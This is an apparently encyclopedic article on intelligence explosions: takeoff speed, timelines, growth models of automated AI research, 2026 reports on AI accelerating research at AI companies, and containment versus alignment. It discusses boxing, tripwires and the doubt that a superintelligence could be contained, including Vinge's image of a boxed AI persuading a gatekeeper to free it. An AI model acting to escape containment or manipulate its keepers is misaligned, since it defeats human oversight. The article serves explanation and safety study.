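# Containing an Intelligence Explosion: Takeoff Speed, Timelines and the Choice between Containment and Alignment

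## What containment, takeoff speed and timelines mean

An intelligence explosion is a self-reinforcing acceleration in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems build better AI systems, compressing years of progress into months or less. Recursive self-improvement drives the explosion, as AI does the research that produces its own more capable successors, with or without human help. No one has yet observed a full explosion, but researchers have argued for decades over how people could stay safe through one. One approach is containment, which many writers call boxing. It means isolating the AI physically and restricting its communication so that it can reach and affect very little. The other approach is alignment, which means making the AI's goals and conduct what its developers and users intend. How well either would work depends a good deal on when the explosion starts and how fast it runs.

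### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) considered a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine before the end of the twentieth century.

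In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explained why the process repeats. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than themselves. It is then also better than people at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people can design. People designed the first machine, so it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, and the sequence continues as long as each machine uses its ability to design a more intelligent one.

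Chalmers distinguishes AI of human level, AI beyond the most intelligent human, and superintelligence, which he places at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. His argument has one premise for reaching each level, and each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create more intelligent ones, such as a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. The argument also assumes that intelligence is a single thing that can be compared across systems, which some people would dispute. The last premise is probably the most open to objection, because it requires each gain in intelligence to bring a comparable gain in the ability to design the next system. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and grants that it raises difficulties. If the gains shrink at every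 step, the explosion fades. He still takes the explosion seriously, and thinks a lack of motivation is the most likely thing to prevent it.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often leave out this condition, and Chalmers and Gizmodo both end the quotation before it. The condition is odd because it makes the machine the adviser on its own control, and its advice is useful only if it is already aligned with its keepers' interests. Good nevertheless did not want to wait for the control problem to be solved, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

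### The senses of "Singularity"

Many people know the intelligence explosion as the Singularity. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced this term in a 1983 opinion article and popularized it with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He used it for the point at which people would have to discard their existing models of the world. Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could arise in several ways, including computers that "wake up", large networks, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He expected a runaway to follow, probably faster than any earlier technical revolution. When he asked what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards,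 he could offer only analogies.

Others have since used the word in different senses. In a loose sense, as Chalmers notes, it covers any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the strictest sense it refers to speed and intelligence going to infinity. In 1996 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky briefly described how speed could do this. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the researchers, and the researchers are themselves AIs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take four years in total. Physical limits rule out infinite speed, but speed could still increase greatly before reaching them. Chalmers also points out that machines could become much faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse.

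Chalmers prefers to use "singularity" for the intelligence explosion that Good described, whatever happens to processing speed and whether or not anything approaches infinity. This definition doesn't specify how fast the explosion happens. The hope of containing a Singularity concerns a sudden intelligence explosion, with Good's mechanism running at something like Vinge's pace, because the system inside the box could then change a great deal before its keepers had time to react.

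### What a system can do and what it tries to do

Containment limits what an AI can do, while alignment shapes what it tries to do. For example, a contained AI might run on an isolated computer and exchange only short texts with a few people. These restrictions are meant to protect the outside world even if the AI's goals are hostile. An aligned AI would not need them, because it would behave well even when free to act. Containment therefore fails if the AI gets past its restrictions, whereas alignment fails if the AI has the wrong goals.

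The philosopher Nick Bostrom built a wider classification on this contrast in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his terms, capability control restricts what an AI can do, while motivation selection, as the EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* defines it, influences what the AI wants to do. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, describes four main kinds of capability control:

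- Boxing keeps interaction between the AI and the outside world to a minimum.
- Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperation is in its interest.
- Stunting limits the AI's faculties or the information it receives.
- Tripwires test the AI without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses some boundary.

Containment in the strict sense is the first of these, though a careful developer would surely add tripwires. Incentive methods fit the class less well. A reward influences only a system that wants it, so this protection, unlike containment, depends on the AI's goals.

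Motivation selection also takes several forms. Developers might write the desired rules or values directly into the system, or give it modest goals that leave it little reason to act on the wider world. They might instead specify a procedure by which the AI works out what people value, so that the machine does the hard intellectual work. Or they might start with a mind whose motives are already acceptable, such as a computer emulation of a human brain, and make it more intelligent.

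Chalmers similarly distinguishes internal constraints, which concern an AI's own structure, from external constraints, which concern its relations with people. His categories do not quite match Bostrom's, because deliberately limiting a machine's faculties is an internal constraint for Chalmers but a form of capability control for Bostrom.

Bostrom regards capability control as only a supplement to motivation selection. In a press report reproduced in Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), he allowed that limits on an AI could be useful early in development, but he did not expect anyone to keep a superintelligent genie "locked up in its bottle forever, or even for a short time". According to a commentary carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), people must therefore have their methods of either kind in place before an AI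 becomes superintelligent, because it may be impossible to constrain afterwards.

*Superintelligence 13* gives a further reason to treat capability control as a stopgap. Boxing, stunting and tripwires seem mostly to stall a superintelligence, and while one developer holds a system back, someone less careful may build an unconstrained one that overtakes it. The summary adds that this may be too pessimistic, because a controlled AI might be almost as useful as a free and well-meaning one, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation. Bostrom's conclusion, which *Superintelligence 14* reports from the same chapter, leaves room for that possibility, since he asks which set of methods is best given the situation rather than which single method is best.

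### Two clocks

Much of "the situation" depends on the timeline and the takeoff speed. The timeline is the time from now until AI can drive an intelligence explosion. The takeoff speed is how quickly AI then goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. *Takeoff*, part of a textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, also distinguishes when powerful AI arrives from what happens afterwards.

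People easily confuse timelines with takeoff speed, perhaps because the most dramatic forecasts combine an early date with a very fast explosion. An explosion could come early or late and be fast or slow. All four combinations are possible, and the table gives an invented example of each.

| | Gradual takeoff | Sudden takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Soon** | AI takes over AI research in 2029, but every new generation needs long experiments and new data centres. Systems far beyond human ability appear ten years later. | AI takes over AI research in 2029 and finds one large software improvement after another. Systems far beyond human ability appear within two months. |
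| **Late** | AI reaches human-level research ability in 2075 and improves at about the pace of an ordinary industry. The climb takes another twenty-five years. | One essential idea is missing for decades while computing hardware piles up. A team finds the idea in 2075, and the hardware already in place is enough to complete the climb in weeks. |

The example of a late, sudden takeoff assumes a hardware overhang, in which large amounts of computing power exist before the software able to use it. Timelines and takeoff speed are therefore not entirely independent, since a later start can mean more hardware and so a faster takeoff. How fast an explosion could go in practice depends on growth equations and bottlenecks, which need separate treatment.

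Vinge's forecast belongs in the soon and sudden box. Chalmers's cautious version of the argument belongs in the late and gradual box because it allows centuries for human-level AI and then decades for each further step, though he thought "within years" a reasonable guess for the last one. The twentieth century ended without the ultraintelligent machine Good expected, and Yudkowsky's 1996 prediction of a Singularity by 2021 also failed, though he had abandoned it long before then. These failures count against the forecasters' timelines but are very little evidence about how fast an explosion would run if one began.

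The word "slow" can also mislead, because even a slow takeoff would be extremely quick by ordinary standards. CeSIA uses "slow takeoff" for an explosion that lasts months or years and "fast takeoff" for one that lasts days or even hours. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whom CeSIA cites, likens a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. Speed is also different from continuity, which is about how predictable the progress is. A takeoff may be fast but follow a smooth curve that forecasters could have predicted, or be slow but include sudden jumps that nobody expected.

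A long timeline gives safety researchers years to study the problem before any system is dangerous, while a gradual takeoff gives them time to correct mistakes once dangerous systems exist. Developers of current language models work largely by correction, patching the next version after someone finds a way around the safeguards. CeSIA expects this practice to continue in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one developers might need safety measures that work the first time.

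### The hope and the standard doubt

The hope of containing an intelligence explosion is at least as old as Vinge's essay. Vinge attributed it to Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology theorist, who agreed that superhuman machines were coming soon and threatened the human position. Drexler argued that people could constrain such machines with rules or physical confinement, then safely examine and use their results.

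The strongest case for containment starts from the fact that an AI can do harm only by affecting something outside itself. People build the channels through which it could do this, and they can count, narrow and monitor them. Containment is therefore a concrete engineering goal, and developers can tell roughly how much progress they have made. Alignment requires people to specify what they want from an AI and then ensure that the AI actually pursues it, and at the current level of effort both tasks may take decades.

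Partial success is also more useful in containment than in alignment. A box that holds for only a year still gives people a year to study the system inside it, but a free superintelligence with nearly the right goals could be a catastrophe. Chalmers gives the example of one that valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence, in which case people could not expect to survive in the long run. Advocates of containment need not claim that any box will last for ever. They can ask for one that holds weaker systems long enough for people to learn how to align stronger ones. Chalmers lends some support to this modest version. He considers it almost certainly impossible to confine a superintelligence, but he thinks the prospects are better with early systems, which people could observe in isolation, slow down if necessary, and release in stages if they proved benign.

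The standard doubt about containment is that a system far more intelligent than its keepers will escape in a way they did not foresee, perhaps by winning over a gatekeeper. A gatekeeper is a person who communicates with the contained AI and could release it or act on its advice. Vinge asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He had little doubt that such a prisoner would eventually offer "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free.

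## How fast an intelligence explosion could run

Economists and AI researchers now model an intelligence explosion with equations adapted from the theory of economic growth, whereas Vinge had only analogies. Most recent work applies these equations to a software-driven explosion, in which AI improves the algorithms, code and training data of its successors while the amount of computing hardware stays fixed. Developers can use better software almost at once, but new chips depend on factories that take years to build. In these equations, progress speeds up if research labour grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

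### The standard model

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give a compact version of the model:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

- A is software quality. The simplest reading is efficiency, meaning how much useful work an AI does with a given amount of computing power (compute).
- dA/dt is the rate at which A rises over time.
- E is effective research labour: the number of researchers, human or artificial, adjusted for their speed and skill.
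- λ (lambda) measures how strongly progress responds to extra labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, some of the extra work duplicates what others are doing.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is above 0, a workforce of fixed size makes smaller and smaller percentage gains.

As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Under full automation, AI systems do the research. If a software improvement halves the compute needed to run one artificial researcher, the same hardware can run twice as many. E is therefore proportional to A, and substituting this into the equation gives a growth rate (for example, the percentage by which A rises per month) proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves.

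Researchers usually express this condition through the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. r is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. At r = 2, a doubling of effort makes the software four times as good, so the fixed hardware supplies four times as much labour for the next round. At r = 0.5, it supplies only about 1.4 times as much, which is too little to keep up the pace, so progress slows. At r = 1, progress continues at a constant rate.

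The claim that E is proportional to A is easy to defend when the software becomes more efficient. It is harder when the AI becomes more capable, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A in this case too, though they admit this is questionable.

### A tenfold acceleration in 17 months

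For a worked example, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three subfields of AI research by Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. In the example, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency, which means halving the compute needed to train an AI to a given level.

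| Doubling of A | Length in months | Months since full automation | Growth rate afterwards, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 2.3 times |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 3.9 times |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 6.6 times |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 11.4 times |

The growth rate passes ten times its starting value after about 17 months, when a year's worth of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks. The acceleration is modest for most of the first year, and most of it comes in the last six months. If the doublings went on forever, infinitely many would fit into about 19 months. But Chan and colleagues point out that computational and physical limits must eventually push r below 1, although it is uncertain how much progress is possible before then.

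The timeline in this example starts at full automation, which no developer has reached. The timing depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. But the economist Charles Jones's growth theory, which underlies the equation, caps λ at 1 because people who work at the same time get in each other's way. If λ is 1 and r stays at about 1.39, β has to be 0.72, and the same arithmetic gives a tenfold acceleration after about 23 months.

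### How well anyone knows r

The central estimates of r in the three subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% credible interval, which has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the model is right, is 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, and 0.38 to 2.71 for the remaining subfield. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

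Other estimates are also mixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, and its estimates of r range from 1 to 4. Tadepalli (2026) compares the published figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The lowest central value is 0.83, for computer chess, and at that value an explosion would fizzle out.

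The strongest reason to suspect the estimates are too high is that compute grew enormously over the years they cover. Some software improvements are valuable only at large scale. The transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models, brings large gains with a lot of training compute but relatively small ones with little. Some historical progress attributed to software may therefore have depended on growing hardware, whereas in a software-driven explosion the hardware stays fixed. Tadepalli cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues that retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. The study accounts for an efficiency gain of 6,930 times between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6 times was independent of scale. The latter figure is much lower than other measures of software progress, but if it is anywhere near right, the historical record is weak evidence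 of what software could do alone.

Other omissions could make the true r higher. Most estimates cover only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and leave out later improvements such as further training for particular tasks or better ways for a model to use tools. They also treat the quality of researchers as interchangeable with their number. If no number of mediocre researchers could replace one genius, gains in capability would add more research labour than the equation allows for.

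Some problems could bias estimates of r in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published in a field, so the result depends on where one draws the field's boundaries. Existing estimates for AI also use training efficiency, whereas the size of an automated workforce depends on inference efficiency, the amount of work a finished model does per unit of compute. Economists have tested these equations on technologies that improve by a few percent a year, far more slowly than technology would improve during an intelligence explosion.

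### Ord's correction

The 19-month limit in the worked example is a mathematical singularity, a finite date before which A passes every finite level. The standard equation produces one whenever r exceeds 1. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) attributes this to the use of a differential equation, which treats feedback as instantaneous, so that each tiny improvement speeds up the next as soon as it exists. (Ord defines r as 1 + λ − β instead of λ/β, but both cross 1 at the same point.) Real AI research proceeds in rounds, because someone has to design, train and test an improved system before it can contribute to its successor. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

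If every round takes three months, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A cannot reach infinity in finite time. Even if each round added the square of A's current level, A would grow very fast but there would still be no singularity.

Ord proves that a singularity requires two things:

- The Zeno condition: the generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. The name recalls Zeno's paradox, in which a runner has to cover infinitely many ever-shorter distances.
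- The boundlessness condition: A must not have an upper limit as the rounds continue.

Rounds of 1/2 year, 1/4 year, 1/8 year and so on meet the Zeno condition because together they take exactly one year. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on don't meet it, because their total grows without limit even though the rounds shrink towards zero. Rounds that shrink only slightly faster can meet it. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is about a hundred years.

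The gains per round matter surprisingly little. In Ord's first example, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, an enormous improvement, yet there is no singularity. In his second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, yet A goes to infinity at a finite date. Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation, similar to one the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, meets both conditions for a singularity because every doubling of computer speed halves the time needed for the next.

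Developers probably couldn't keep shortening the rounds in this way. A successor to the most advanced chip-making technology might take decades, and a better pre-training method takes months. Some loops, such as an AI redesigning its own scaffold (the program that supplies a model with tools and instructions), take only seconds. But the quick loops improve only a small part of the system, and Ord expects each to run out of gains if the rest stays the same. Every kind of loop probably has a minimum time for each improvement.

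If so, Ord expects an explosion to pass through several phases. At first people do the research and AI improves exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds become shorter and the percentage rate climbs. Once the rounds can get no shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much steeper than at first. Finally, AI levels off near a ceiling, which might come from the hardware, the training data or the type of algorithm. That ceiling could lie well below the limits of intelligence itself. The steep exponential phase depends on each round improving AI by a constant percentage, which Ord considers plausible but does not try to prove. If each round added only a fixed amount, growth in that phase would be linear.

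This result corrects the mathematics but is only weakly reassuring about speed. Ord stresses that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of human research into each year. His result also makes an explosion harder to recognize. If growth rates rose from 10% to 20% to 30% a month and the pattern continued, A would never become infinite in finite time, though the early figures might look like the start of a singularity. Even the growth rates depend on the choice of scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a player of fixed strength.

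### Bottlenecks

The worked example includes only labour and the difficulty of finding ideas. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) add data, human labour for tasks that AI cannot do, and compute for experiments, training and running the AI researchers. A shortage of any of these could weaken the loop.

**Compute for experiments.** AI researchers need hardware to test their ideas. Whether limited hardware stops an explosion depends on how well thought can replace experiments. If the two are good substitutes, a huge artificial workforce can keep making progress on existing hardware by choosing and designing experiments more carefully. If they are complements, the extra researchers will mostly wait for hardware. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

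When σ is below 1, there is a limit to how much labour alone can achieve. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example in which σ is about 0.83 and an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by only about 30 times. That limit would rule out unending acceleration, but it is three times the tenfold speed-up in Chan and colleagues' example.

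Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how much more compute per employee OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. Their first model gives σ = 2.58, so compute and labour are strong substitutes and an explosion needs only r above 1. Their second model measures compute by the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Each of these experiments becomes more expensive as the models grow. This model gives σ = −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments, and an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as AI improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider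 fairly implausible.

Neither number deserves much confidence. The data consist of 27 observations, one per company per year. Lacking better data, Whitfill and Wu set research compute at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. In the first model, calculating the price of compute differently lowers σ to 0.89, which is below the threshold.

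An explosion is also less likely in the intermediate case where σ is exactly 1. Only labour's share of the research input then feeds back, which reduces r in proportion. An automatically generated summary of Ho and Whitfill's post gives compute a weight of about two thirds. That would divide r by about three and bring all their central estimates below 1.

The two models differ mainly on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large systems. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small scales with some success. An AI that did this better than people could avoid much of the bottleneck. Data could also be a bottleneck. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of AI progress beyond 2028, so recent systems increasingly learn from their own attempts at problems with checkable answers. AI research offers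 many such problems, but in fields such as biology, checking answers requires slow, costly laboratory work.

The standard model assumes that AI can do all the research. If it can do only part, the tasks left to humans may limit the pace of research, however fast AI does the rest. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Davidson, Halperin and others showing that an explosion is still possible if automation advances fast enough in both software and hardware, but they know of no data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

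Tadepalli builds this problem into the model. He objects to the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, because that would mean some number of first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans become the bottleneck. Improving capability alone spreads the same compute over more tasks, so the artificial workforce never grows.

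Efficiency and capability each have their own r, and an explosion needs both to exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth of AI efficiency (0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale) by the growth of research staff at AI companies (0.86 a year) and gets 1.07. For capability, he uses the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time they take a skilled person, and gets 3.45. Efficiency is therefore more likely to be the bottleneck. When he repeated the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, efficiency had the lower r 80% of the time.

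Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because it reflects the ranges he chose for the inputs. Most of the uncertainty comes from one input, the rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. The conclusion that efficiency is the tighter constraint seems fairly solid within the model, but the model omits experimental compute, which makes an explosion look easier than it may be. The model also never reaches full automation. It treats an AI's superhuman judgement about what to research only as greater efficiency, which could make an explosion look harder.

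**Training runs.** The largest training runs can now take three months or more. At most five would fit into the 17 months of the worked example, during which software quality rises several hundredfold. By the end, quality doubles every two weeks, so a three-month run would have to raise it about a hundredfold to keep up. Developers could avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, or by using better algorithms to reach a given level with a shorter run. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how far either method can go. Training time is where Ord's minimum generation time would first matter in practice.

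**Limits on parallel work.** Even with unlimited compute, a million researchers cannot do a million times as much useful work as one. The standard model allows for diminishing returns through λ, but it still implies that enough researchers could achieve any rate of progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He imagines a huge number of today's engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. They could not do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds, each depending on the one before.

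AI research has the same problem in two forms. Many computations within an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, and researchers have to share results and avoid repeating each other's work. Trammell uses the term parallelization technology for whatever lets more researchers work productively at the same time, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as the artificial workforce grows, the standard result still holds. If it improves more slowly but still faster than AI technology in general, an explosion happens but takes longer. If it can sustain only exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

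Nobody has measured which of these cases applies. AI agents should be much easier to coordinate than human researchers, since they can start with identical knowledge and share their work without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. But at present the agents also have strongly correlated biases, so a large team may contribute fewer distinct ideas than its size suggests. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and recording when additional agents stop helping.

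### Sudden or gradual

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated takeoff speed at length in 2008, before these models existed, on the blog they then shared. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to improve its own design could go from below human level to far above it within weeks or even hours, inside a single project. He pointed to human evolution, in which fairly small changes to an ape's brain had enormous consequences, and to nuclear chain reactions, which fade when each fission causes slightly less than one further fission and run away when it causes slightly more.

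Hanson replied that progress usually comes from many small innovations, which spread through trade and imitation, so one project would be unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world. He still thought that the whole economy might one day double in a month or less, but he expected many firms and countries to take part. In his 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff for a slightly different reason. He argued that before anyone builds an AI capable of transforming research, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that already speeds it up considerably. He expected the world economy to double over four years before it first doubled over a single year.

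Yudkowsky's chain reaction closely corresponds to the condition r > 1. The central estimates for AI research give his premise some support because they suggest that software improvements could keep driving further improvements without new hardware. The newer work also weakens Hanson's case against a local explosion. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers, if expert-level AI needs about as much compute to run as current systems. Leading AI companies employ only thousands. Hanson's emphasis on diminishing returns and on inputs that a single project cannot easily multiply has held up better. Every version of the model includes diminishing returns through β, and the limits on experiments and parallel work would reduce the value of those two million researchers by an unknown amount.

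The premise that an explosion could take hours has been weakened the most. Even with no bottlenecks and favourable returns, a tenfold acceleration takes well over a year in the standard calculation, and the need to train and test each generation makes the final, fastest stretch doubtful. But the equations assume that software quality rises smoothly, so we can't use them to judge whether a single new idea might produce a sudden jump. They are therefore limited evidence against Yudkowsky and only weak evidence for Christiano's view that progress will be continuous.

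They do suggest that his economic measure could miss an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues point out that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology in general by much, because laboratory experiments, supply chains and regulation would still take time. AI research could then run ten times faster inside a few companies while the world economy grew at about its usual rate.

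## When the explosion might start

If AI research can speed up inside a few companies while the wider economy hardly changes, the first signs of an explosion will be in those companies' internal records. Anthropic and OpenAI published some figures from their records in 2026, and in November an outside group estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. It is unclear whether this acceleration could sustain itself. Forecast dates for what comes next range from 2027 to 2050, partly because the forecasts are for different events.

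### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude model "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (R&D), up from less than 1% in February. The figure is based on a scale, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, where AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution without human involvement.

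Anthropic based these ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

Even an accurate figure for AI's share of the work would be a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research. If researchers did their tasks one after another, and AI made 26% of that work instantaneous without helping with the rest, the whole process would run only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the other tasks, or smaller, because people have to check its work.

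OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. OpenAI's claim is about the kind of task its system can do, while Anthropic's is about the share of work at a given level, so the claims don't show which company is further ahead.

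Both companies defined their own milestones and judged whether they had met them. Outsiders can test released models, but they learn only a little about research inside the companies that way. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI, as an ordinary user, to train a language model from scratch. The AI did so from a single prompt and then found some improvements, but the result was far weaker than the AI that built it. Conitzer concludes that AI can automate many of the steps, but this doesn't establish that it can design a better successor. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reports a less favourable test from November 2026 in *Our latest work*. It gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest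 scorers on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

### An outside estimate of the acceleration

In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, reviewed the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's February risk report. It found the conclusion inadequately supported, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

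METR later examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on test results for unreleased models, records of training compute and interviews with about 15 employees. It concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times.

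The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025 this number has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore be specific to Anthropic. The tests are also weighted towards tasks with easily checked answers, and progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. Both would make the acceleration look larger than it is.

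METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, a pace of 1.9 times would have been about 1.2 times without it. Most of this help still comes from AI assisting human researchers.

The causal estimate is hard for anyone else to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this drawback, arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

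Employees gave much higher figures for their own productivity. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into them and individual gains do not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

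Nobody knows how much a given gain in staff productivity speeds up overall progress. When Anthropic's staff were reporting smaller gains, the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, estimating that researchers would need to work about 5 times as fast, rather than the roughly 40 times that Anthropic's claim would imply.

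Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments, has a threshold at about the point where the rate of progress doubles. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the speed-up is plausibly attributable to AI. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its internal AI development closely.

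In its August risk report, Anthropic said its models had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but says it is plausible that they had already reached the threshold.

Anthropic changed its position on 10 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which the company says it has met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A document dated one day earlier says its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, though "this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's expected progress. The August finding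 is out of date, but the new one is based partly on a forecast.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

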